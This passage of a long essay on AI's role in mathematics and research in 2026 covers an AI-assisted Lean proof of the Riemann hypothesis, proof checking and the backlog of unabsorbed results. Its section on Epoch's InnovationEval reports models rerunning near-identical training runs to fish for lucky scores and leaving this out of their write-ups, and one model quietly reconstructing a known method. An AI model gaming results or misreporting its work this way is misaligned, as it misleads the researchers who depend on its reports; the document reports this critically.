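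That verdict came in the first few days, when the proof had no readable version. It also compared the full proof with the quasi-Riemann proof, and the full proof's ingredients could differ from the earlier ones without being new to mathematics. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was theory-building and how much used existing techniques.

Alpöge's account has elements of both. He calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, and theta lifts are a standard tool. He expected mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at the use of √X theta lifts in a row, but immediately added, "And yet, what else could it be?" That is close to Gowers's standard of being surprising yet natural in hindsight, though Alpöge is describing his own proof.

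The simpler argument for Weil's and Deligne's theorems may be as interesting as the chain. Proving those theorems took 24 years and a rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and Alpöge says the new argument makes one of mathematicians' proudest achievements "very simple". But his outline still uses cohomology, so it shortens the last part of the route to the theorems without replacing Grothendieck's theory.

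A more reliable test of the chain is whether it makes other problems tractable. It has made a good start, because the same method proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Axiom Math's extension covers the zeta functions of some further number systems. By 30 November an independent check had confirmed that the extension's Lean code builds and relies on three outside results, but nobody had yet confirmed that those results match the published theorems. All these problems are closely related to the original. The case for calling the chain of lifts a new concept will be much stronger if it helps with a problem unrelated to zeta functions.

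Even specialists could not yet derive the central bound in ordinary mathematical prose. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from one such bound but does not derive the bound's main arithmetic part. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, which should eventually make it easier to see which parts of the proof might be new.

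### The problems that stayed open

A list of solved problems makes any solver look good. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passes on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, a success rate of 2 percent. The source was second-hand at best, although Persiflage thought the number was in the expected range. (A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results, which would push the rate up.)

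If the rumour is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the August results cost closer to $100,000 than $2,000. That is about $10,000 per solved problem, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

In October, the model tried about 4,000 problems, according to an apparently official count, and solved 372 families of problems, a success rate of roughly 9 percent. If failures also took three hours each, each success took about 32 hours of computing on average. The rate isn't directly comparable with August's, since the model and the list of problems were both different, and one family can contain several problems. The model could probably have achieved a much higher rate, because OpenAI mostly gave it only one prompt per problem.

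This matters more for building a theory than for proving as many theorems as possible. Someone collecting theorems can take the 9 percent that AI solves and ignore the rest, but a theory needs particular results, often in a particular order. If an AI had a 9 percent chance with each result, and the chances were independent, it would get through five in a row about six times in a million. Even at 90 percent, it would complete a chain of 30 only about 4 percent of the time. These figures are too pessimistic, because a good theorist who gets stuck looks for another route, as Alpöge did repeatedly. But they show why a few hundred solved problems from a long list are weaker evidence of AI's ability to build theory than they seem.

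The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against this worry. thezvi points out that one could reasonably suspect that the earlier successes were just the famous problems that happened to suit AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. It is only one problem, however, and P versus NP, which is about as famous, is still open.

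People posed all these problems, and posing them was part of the theoretical work. Riemann had to connect the zeros of a function to the primes before anyone could ask where the zeros were. The Hindustan Times notes that a calculator could not subtract three from two until people had developed negative numbers. Researchers call creating such frameworks "theory building", and the newspaper's article said it was unclear whether AI had mastered it. According to thezvi, no one could show in October that AI was better than people at making conjectures.

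Mathematicians had accumulated well-stated open problems for more than a century, and AI went through hundreds of them in a few weeks. The pace of 2026 may not last once AI has solved the ones it can.

### Forecasts that came too late

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2026. In August, after Claude's partial result, Scientific American wrote that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, and Maynard saw "no pathway" from that result to the full hypothesis. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as late as July and still 2035 a week before the proof. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05 percent and called any estimate above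 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

Terence Tao's forecast is the most informative, because he gave reasons. In March he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians value problems like this one because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. In mid-October, ten days after Alpöge and Claude had started work and 35 days before the announcement, he thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050" for a solution. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* describes him as expecting people and machines to solve it together, using both a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.

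This doesn't give a reliable compression factor. The date Tao guessed was 24 years away and the work took 41 days, a ratio of more than 200, but his guess already allowed for help from AI, and nobody knows how long people alone would have taken. A factor for the whole of number theory would also have to count the problems on which there was no progress.

Tao was right that people and AI would solve the problem together, but wrong that this needed a new kind of AI. Specialists still have to examine the proof to determine whether he was also wrong that it needed a new mathematical concept. If the proof contains one, a mathematician and an AI found it within six weeks, so new concepts need not take decades. If the proof is an enormous combination of existing tools, mathematicians were wrong to think that a problem they had studied for 167 years needed a new concept, and some other questions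 that seem to need new concepts may not need them either.

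## Checking and understanding what AI produced

Telling whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept requires understanding the proof, and Alpöge did not follow all of it when he released it. Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* treats finding a proof as the first of five stages a result goes through before becoming part of mathematics. AI has sped up the first two stages a great deal and the other three much less.

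### Tao's five stages

Proof generation and verification come first, then exposition, which means writing up the result. In publication, editors and referees decide whether to accept the result, and other mathematicians digest it and start to use it. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find a better proof, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it from textbooks.

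| Stage | What AI has done or is likely to do, as Tao saw it in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proof generation | Much faster in many cases |
| Verification | Much faster in many cases, thanks to Lean and similar languages |
| Exposition | Fluent writing that often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones |
| Publication | More papers for the same volunteer referees, though AI could filter out the worst |
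| Canonicalization | The slowest stage, and the one AI can help with least |

Tao expects results to pile up in front of each slow stage, which he calls "proof indigestion".

Verification sped up within a few months. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean took five to ten times as long as writing the proof. By 21 June, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), AI was finishing almost every such task in one of Tao's number theory projects within hours. Only weeks before, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to claim and finish the same tasks.

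Kevin Buzzard began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 2024, with a grant for several years' work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed a translation that runs to 14 million lines in eleven days. Thomas Hales and his collaborators took about eleven years, from 2003 to 2014, to check by computer his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls.

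### The Riemann proof after its release

Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 603 days to finish it. Two independent programs checked the whole proof, one in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and the other in just under 28 minutes.

The volunteers and developers behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within a day. They described their checks in a joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all obtained the same file of raw proof. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted that file. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker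 is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that, given the axioms of set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

None of this would help if the code proved the wrong theorem. Fortunately, Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file, out of reach of Alpöge's code, and used two programs to confirm that his theorem matched it exactly. (A later article, Hindustan Times (2026), said nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed the statement of either the Riemann or the new Navier–Stokes proof. For the Riemann proof, the joint statement shows otherwise.)

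The statement is harder to confirm when no agreed version exists. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own Lean version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, and relating the two took a further Lean argument. Readers can also mistake which theorem a Lean proof covers, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) describes an example. Calderón's problem is whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object reveal how well each part of its interior conducts. One group of results in OpenAI's October release concerned this problem. The group had a published Lean proof, but only for a case where the measurements don't settle the answer. OpenAI published no Lean proof of the theorem about a case where they do. A reader who knew only that the group came with a Lean proof could easily have thought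 it covered that theorem.

Most of the Riemann proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge wrote on 24 November that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. He had joked that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, a figure that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and others reported as fact. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science (2026). One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other, written to be readable, has about 300,000. A proof that people can follow may well be longer than the shortest one that passes a computer check.

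Lean made this shortening fairly safe, since anyone could rerun the check after each change. Writers have no comparable way to check whether an explanation works. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write an account of the ideas in the proof. By 22 November, two days after the release, it had reached 265 pages, but several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers could readily follow.

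Alpöge's decision to release a proof he didn't fully understand divided mathematicians. Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended it, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge had found the right book and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Tao had proposed a stricter rule in August, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under his rule, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has checked it.

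If Alpöge had followed that rule, other mathematicians would have had to wait for him to learn the parts of the subject he hadn't mastered. Because he didn't follow it, Anthropic's shorter versions and Rubinstein's account appeared within a week. People had to sort through 17 million lines, but AI did much of the sorting, so it took them less work than it would have a year earlier.

### What digestion involves

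Sometimes a proof is easy to check but hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample from July can be undone near every point, yet it sends three different points to the same place. A short calculation confirms this, but it's hard to see why the formula works. It requires about 1,300 coefficients to cancel out, far more than someone designing such a map is free to choose.

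In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains most of why the counterexample works using polynomial multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the cubic changes slightly, its factors also move only slightly, and one can still tell which was the linear polynomial. So the multiplication can be undone locally but not globally, which is nearly a counterexample. Finally, Tao restricts the pairs to a set that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He checks by calculation that this works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

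Alpöge announced the counterexample on 20 July, and Lean checks of it appeared the same day (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Tao posted his explanation on 21 July, so he had little more than a day to work on it, though he doesn't say how many hours he spent. He had help, since others had already found a geometric explanation. He rewrote it with less algebraic geometry and discussed the problem with a chatbot.

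A day seems to be near the fast end of the range. The HRT conjecture says that if you shift several copies of a signal, each by a different amount in time and frequency, no combination of the copies will cancel out. Tao's *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, published on 6 August, explains a counterexample to it. There is no record of the counterexample's date or of how many hours he spent, so the two posts can't be compared for speed.

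Longer arguments have needed more help to check. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. He and Claude had written a paper of nearly 100 pages, which Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a column in Quanta Magazine. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined the argument, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Abouzaid said in September that the formal proof was making people confident of the result, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's argument had only just begun.

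The 3SUM and shortest-paths proof was in better shape when it reached readers. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model proved that these two standard problems can be solved slightly faster than most computer scientists thought possible. Before the paper came out in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, experts on such problems, simplified the proof and strengthened the result. This suggests that working to understand and explain a proof can lead directly to new theory.

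In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) doubts that digesting AI-generated mathematics can become the mathematician's main job. Weinreich thinks people come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, and describes Tao's Jacobian post as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao's disclosure, however, mentions only discussions with a chatbot and its confirmation of several calculations. Weinreich is probably right that writing a proof teaches more than reading one, but mathematicians learned most of the theorems they use from other people's books and lectures, and still build on them.

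### How fast a backlog grows

If results arrive at rate a and people absorb them at rate m, the backlog grows at a − m. How large m is depends on how many specialists are available, how much time they give, and how long each result takes them.

Suppose 100 suitable specialists each spend one day a week on the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release. Together they do 20 weeks of full-time work per calendar week. Nobody has measured how long a family takes to absorb, so the table below uses three possible figures. Four weeks of full-time work seems a reasonable middle guess, since Weinreich points out that explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience often takes a whole graduate course. The last two columns show what would happen if a release of the same size came out every month.

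| Full-time work per family | Time to clear the October release | Monthly growth in the backlog | Specialists needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 19 weeks | 285 families | 430 |
| 4 weeks | 74 weeks | 350 families | 1,700 |
| 12 weeks | 4.3 years | 365 families | 5,200 |

In the middle row, a year of such releases would leave about 4,200 families unabsorbed. Finding 1,700 specialists isn't impossible, since the world has tens of thousands of research mathematicians. But an expert on fluid flow can't help much with a backlog in number theory, so the backlogs in some fields would be far longer than the average.

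People only have to keep up with the results that somebody needs, though, and choosing those is much quicker than digesting all 372 families. If the 100 specialists started with the 90 problems that rank among the 500 most important, at four weeks each, they would finish in 18 weeks.

The same model applies to compressing decades of theory. If mathematicians could only just keep up with their own output and AI multiplied it by 30, they would have to absorb each result 30 times as fast or ignore 29 in every 30. They could also combine the two, for example by absorbing a fifth of the results six times as fast. Weinreich thinks they were already falling behind before AI. Many good papers have no citations, and editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work.

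The quality of the writing also affects m. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) complains that OpenAI split its 372 results over 719 documents, failed to credit ideas properly, and left in errors serious enough to justify retraction. Huiberts argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. OpenAI saved itself a lot of work by skipping this explanation, but every reader then has to work out the new steps separately.

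### Verification debt

Mathematicians may start to use results before anyone has checked them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. The debt begins when someone stops treating an unchecked idea as a guess and uses it as a premise. It grows with each further result that depends on the idea, because an error in the idea would affect them all.

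Small risks add up quickly when a result relies on many manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew 3 of the 722 manuscripts in its October release, or about 0.4 percent. If that were the true error rate, and the errors were independent, a result that relied on 30 such manuscripts would have about a 12 percent chance of relying on at least one flawed one. The true rate could easily be higher, since people find errors only in the manuscripts they examine closely. But mathematicians can often repair a proof when one of its premises fails.

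A computer check removes most of this debt. By November, people had built further proofs on several of OpenAI's Lean proofs. One used OpenAI's zero-free region for the zeta function to prove results about class numbers, which measure how far factorisation into primes fails in other number systems. Two others separately extended OpenAI's bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices from the complex numbers to all fields. Each of these Lean proofs is as secure as the one it builds on, whether or not anybody has understood the earlier proof. The remaining risk is that a statement doesn't mean what people think it means, and later results can inherit that risk.

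Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend keeping a map of which claims depend on which, with points at which a responsible person must either check the outstanding claims or openly accept the risk. They don't want people to check everything, since that would halt research, but they insist that an AI can't verify a claim by itself. That rule makes sense for the sciences in general, which are their subject, but it seems too strict for a Lean proof, where the person needs to check only the statement.

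Mathematicians had this kind of debt long before AI. An influential 1996 paper claimed that the six-sphere could not have a complex structure. Experts now think the paper was wrong, and it may have been one reason people struggled to find the structure.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups much as primes are of whole numbers. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 further pages. A more unified version began to appear in 1994 and was still unfinished in 2023, after ten volumes.

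So absorption took more than 40 years, and for about 20 of them the proof was incomplete. Group theorists still built on the classification throughout, usually by checking each kind of group on its list, which they could do without having read the proof.

### How mathematicians and the companies responded

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came out in June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands and makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and policymakers. Tao quotes several. Authors should disclose the tools they use, because AI can introduce material that makes a paper harder to review. They should provide exact references and, where feasible, formal proofs to make reviewing easier. They should also search actively for the sources of an idea, since automated tools are poor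 at crediting them. Credit and responsibility should stay with people.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs. That would raise m by giving them a reason to do this work, which they now do largely without pay or credit.

The tone sharpened after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September. On 11 September a group of Fields medallists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and the mathematical community, and about 8,000 people had endorsed it by the end of the month, according to Weinreich. Ten days after the statement, nine leading mathematicians set up an advisory group to guide the companies. Weinreich's own call for total opposition to AI in mathematics led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which soon had about 700 members. Tao's essay offers a reason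 for the conflict. AI companies profit from achievements they can demonstrate and advertise, such as solved problems, but these may no longer reliably indicate that understanding and the training of students are advancing too.

The companies have responded to some of the complaints by fixing individual results. OpenAI revised or withdrew some of its October entries. Alpöge accepted the criticism of his six-sphere paper, and the shorter versions of the Riemann proof appeared the day after he conceded that its code was a mess. But these repairs came after publication, and Huiberts had complained that authors should do this work beforehand.

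AI may soon do more of the exposition. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, experts graded four AI systems' solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was nearly flawless or needed only minor revision. If AI has learned to write acceptable proofs of that kind, it will probably learn to write longer ones. Tao assumes steady progress, which also implies considerably better exposition.

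Tao warns that smoother writing isn't always easier to learn from. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI might make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. When young, Tao worked through the difficult papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain and came to understand how Bourgain thought. But an AI could mark the hard steps if asked, and could answer readers' questions at any hour. The firmer limit is the time someone needs to read the explanation and think it through. In the table above, cutting the work from four weeks to one makes absorption four times as fast. To make it 30 times as fast, the same specialist would have to absorb a family of results in about five hours.

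### When people need to understand a result

A result that takes a long time to understand delays the next one only if someone has to understand it first. They might need to understand it to trust it, to decide what to do next, or to use it.

Trust requires very little reading when a computer can check the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case even so, because experts had vetted the statement in advance. Thirty years of new theory would bring many new definitions for people to examine, since a theorem about a badly chosen definition can pass every check and still tell them nothing they wanted to know. (In subjects that no computer can check, they would have to examine the arguments too.)

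Steering can require understanding. Alpöge got started because he recognised an old method in OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros, which nobody could have done from the statement of the theorem. By the end, though, he was steering an argument he only partly followed, and in his words Claude "far outpaced" him. A project called Tau Ceti goes further. According to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, it launched in July 2026 as a library of mathematics that AI writes and other AI reviews, while people own the plans for what it should cover. If that works, people could steer by setting goals, without having to understand each step.

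Many uses of a theorem don't require understanding its proof. The Riemann proof immediately turned the many results that assume the hypothesis into theorems, although nobody could yet explain it. Other uses depend on the ideas in the proof. Mathematicians had hoped for methods they could apply elsewhere, and James Maynard said, "We really wanted to know why it was true". An AI might be able to extract those methods and apply them itself. Axiom Math extended the proof to further number systems nine days after the release, which suggests that a method can spread before people have understood it.

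Tao gives one reason why AI might still depend on human absorption. Today's systems learned from textbooks and papers that mathematicians had reworked over generations, so theory that nobody has reworked might be poor material for the next advance. This would seriously limit AI if only people could do the reworking. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof by more than 99 percent in five days, which is some evidence that AI can do part of it. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily a better foundation, and canonicalization also involves choosing the right definitions and level of generality. AI has not yet shown that it can do this across a whole subject.

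On another view, theory never advances faster than people can absorb it. In a 1994 essay that Tao quotes, William Thurston argued that mathematicians' success depends on whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not on how many theorems they prove. By that standard, an unread proof in Lean is hardly progress yet, and the compression factor should count only what people have understood. If AI produced 372 families of results a month and the 100 specialists absorbed them at four weeks each, people would understand about 22 families a month, and the factor would be 17 times smaller than if it counted theorems.

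## Trials, field data and expert estimates of how far AI speeds research

Most of what the public knows about AI's work in mathematics in 2026 comes from successful attempts. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, we also need trials in which researchers choose the tasks in advance, count the failures and compare the results with human work. Researchers have run a few such trials, mostly in AI research, and AI did much worse in them than its record in mathematics would suggest.

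### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI can invent something as good as a human invention it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a first round based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong existing method to improve on. Without internet access, they had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

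On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores through lucky variation. Their logs show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. If people have to check every AI-written paper this way, they lose much of the time AI saves.

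Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but dropped it after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score, so having the new concept wasn't enough to make it work as well. Fable 5.1 abandoned an idea that people had already shown to be good, which suggests it couldn't tell a bad idea from a good one that wasn't working yet.

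This was a single invention, and it may have been an unusually hard one to match.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less clearly defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to answer each one in a paper good enough for that conference. The original authors graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors had spent months on their papers. If a question had taken them three months, an agent that answered it in six days would have worked about 15 times as fast.

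The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

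One question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resembles the data it learned from. The agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly by testing them on artificial examples. It then spent the rest of the six days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The other question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it dropped two of them and stopped exploring after five hours because the first had given some encouraging results.

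Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. In 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its reviews too much weight. Neither agent started over, although both had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

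Unlike the models in Epoch's test, these agents didn't inflate their results. They began with bold claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in much the same way. That agent did find realistic data to test on, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had run a large enough experiment.

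Two papers are a very small sample. An AI that could succeed at half of all such projects would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. They report that they couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. This could also partly explain its 2 percent in Epoch's test.

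### Judging its own work

Epoch has also tested newer models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how useful a model is for research.

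On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could limit the benefit of running more copies of an AI. A thousand copies can produce a thousand candidate theories overnight, but something must then choose among them, and an AI that favours whatever looks like its own work may well reject the best one. In mathematics, a proof checker does much of this selection, but it can't choose between two definitions.

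*Conjecture Machines*, a 2026 article based on conversations with ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### What happens when code gets cheap

In the trials so far, AI worked alone. Most researchers who use AI today hand over only part of their work, and the best data on this kind of use comes from programmers.

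*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that AI helped people write more code without making it noticeably worse, but it doesn't show whether the firm got twice as much useful software. Because doubling was the target, the developers may have stopped there or split their work into smaller changes to reach it. The share reversed is also a limited measure of usefulness, because a firm will usually reverse a change that breaks something but may never notice that a change wasn't needed.

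Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the software, but one might then have expected more downloads.

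If releases grow as a power of coding activity, as in economists' models of duplicated effort, then 2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases implies an exponent of about 0.25. That is close to the lowest values anyone has defended for AI research. With that exponent, 30 times as many releases would take about 600,000 times as much coding. Nobody knows whether the relation holds so far outside the range that Demirer and colleagues measured, and it probably wouldn't if AI also took over designing, reviewing and deciding what to release. Still, the measured gap shows that growth in one activity can overstate growth in the final product.

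AI companies' figures on their own use of AI have the same problem. OpenAI reported that its staff's use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months, but cautioned that such numbers don't measure research progress (quoted in thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

Software is an imperfect stand-in for theory. Before a company releases a program, the program has to fit with existing code, pass review by colleagues and be useful to customers. A theorem can be true without any of that, and a computer can check a formal proof, whereas tests rarely show that a program is free of bugs. So theory might escape much of the delay that Demirer and colleagues found. But programmers can usually find another small, separate job for an AI to do, while a theorist who needs one particular lemma gets nothing from a hundred others, so results from programming may overstate how much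 AI would help with theory.

Downloads have a closer parallel in theoretical research, because users have limited time to try new software, just as specialists have limited time to absorb new mathematics.

### What AI researchers expect

The field data covers modest speed-ups, and the only evidence on much larger ones comes from models and opinions. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced every employee, each as skilled as that employee and 30 times as fast. The company could then do 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

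The table gives their estimates for progress in AI capabilities, with the compression factor that each implies.

| Researcher | Years of progress at the usual pace, and the time they would take | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

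None of them expected a 30-fold speedup, even with 900 times as much thinking. Most said the main reason was the time and computing that experiments need. Amdahl's law shows roughly what their estimates imply. If thinking took almost no time, a 3-fold speedup would mean that waiting for experiments takes up a third of research time now, and a 20-fold speedup would mean that it takes up a twentieth.

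The five researchers disagreed most about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same computing power. Researcher 3 guessed that better decisions about how to use people and computers would speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 5 guessed 5 percent. The five answers span nearly the whole range of the old argument over whether one kind of work can substitute for another. One researcher said that competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could. Another pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them.

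The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional contacts, so the sample can't represent the field. Forethought thinks the interviewees' views are most typical of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewees were also guessing about a situation that nobody has seen, more than two years before the models of late 2026.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a day-and-a-half workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about how much AI would speed up research. Among those with strong views, some expected AI to automate most of AI research quickly, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants still broadly agreed that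 an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for.

The participants described some speed-ups they had already seen. One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another, from an AI company, had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Both examples are of single tasks, and someone who picks the tasks that suit AI best will see large speed-ups. Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

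They warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two camps disagree about how AI research works. The rejected papers are a good example. Someone in the first camp can say that the agents already do the engineering and that judgment will follow in a model or two. Someone in the second can say that judgment was always the hard part. (The evidence isn't fully independent of the workshop, since Helen Toner and Steve Newman helped to write both studies.)

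### Which of these limits apply to theory

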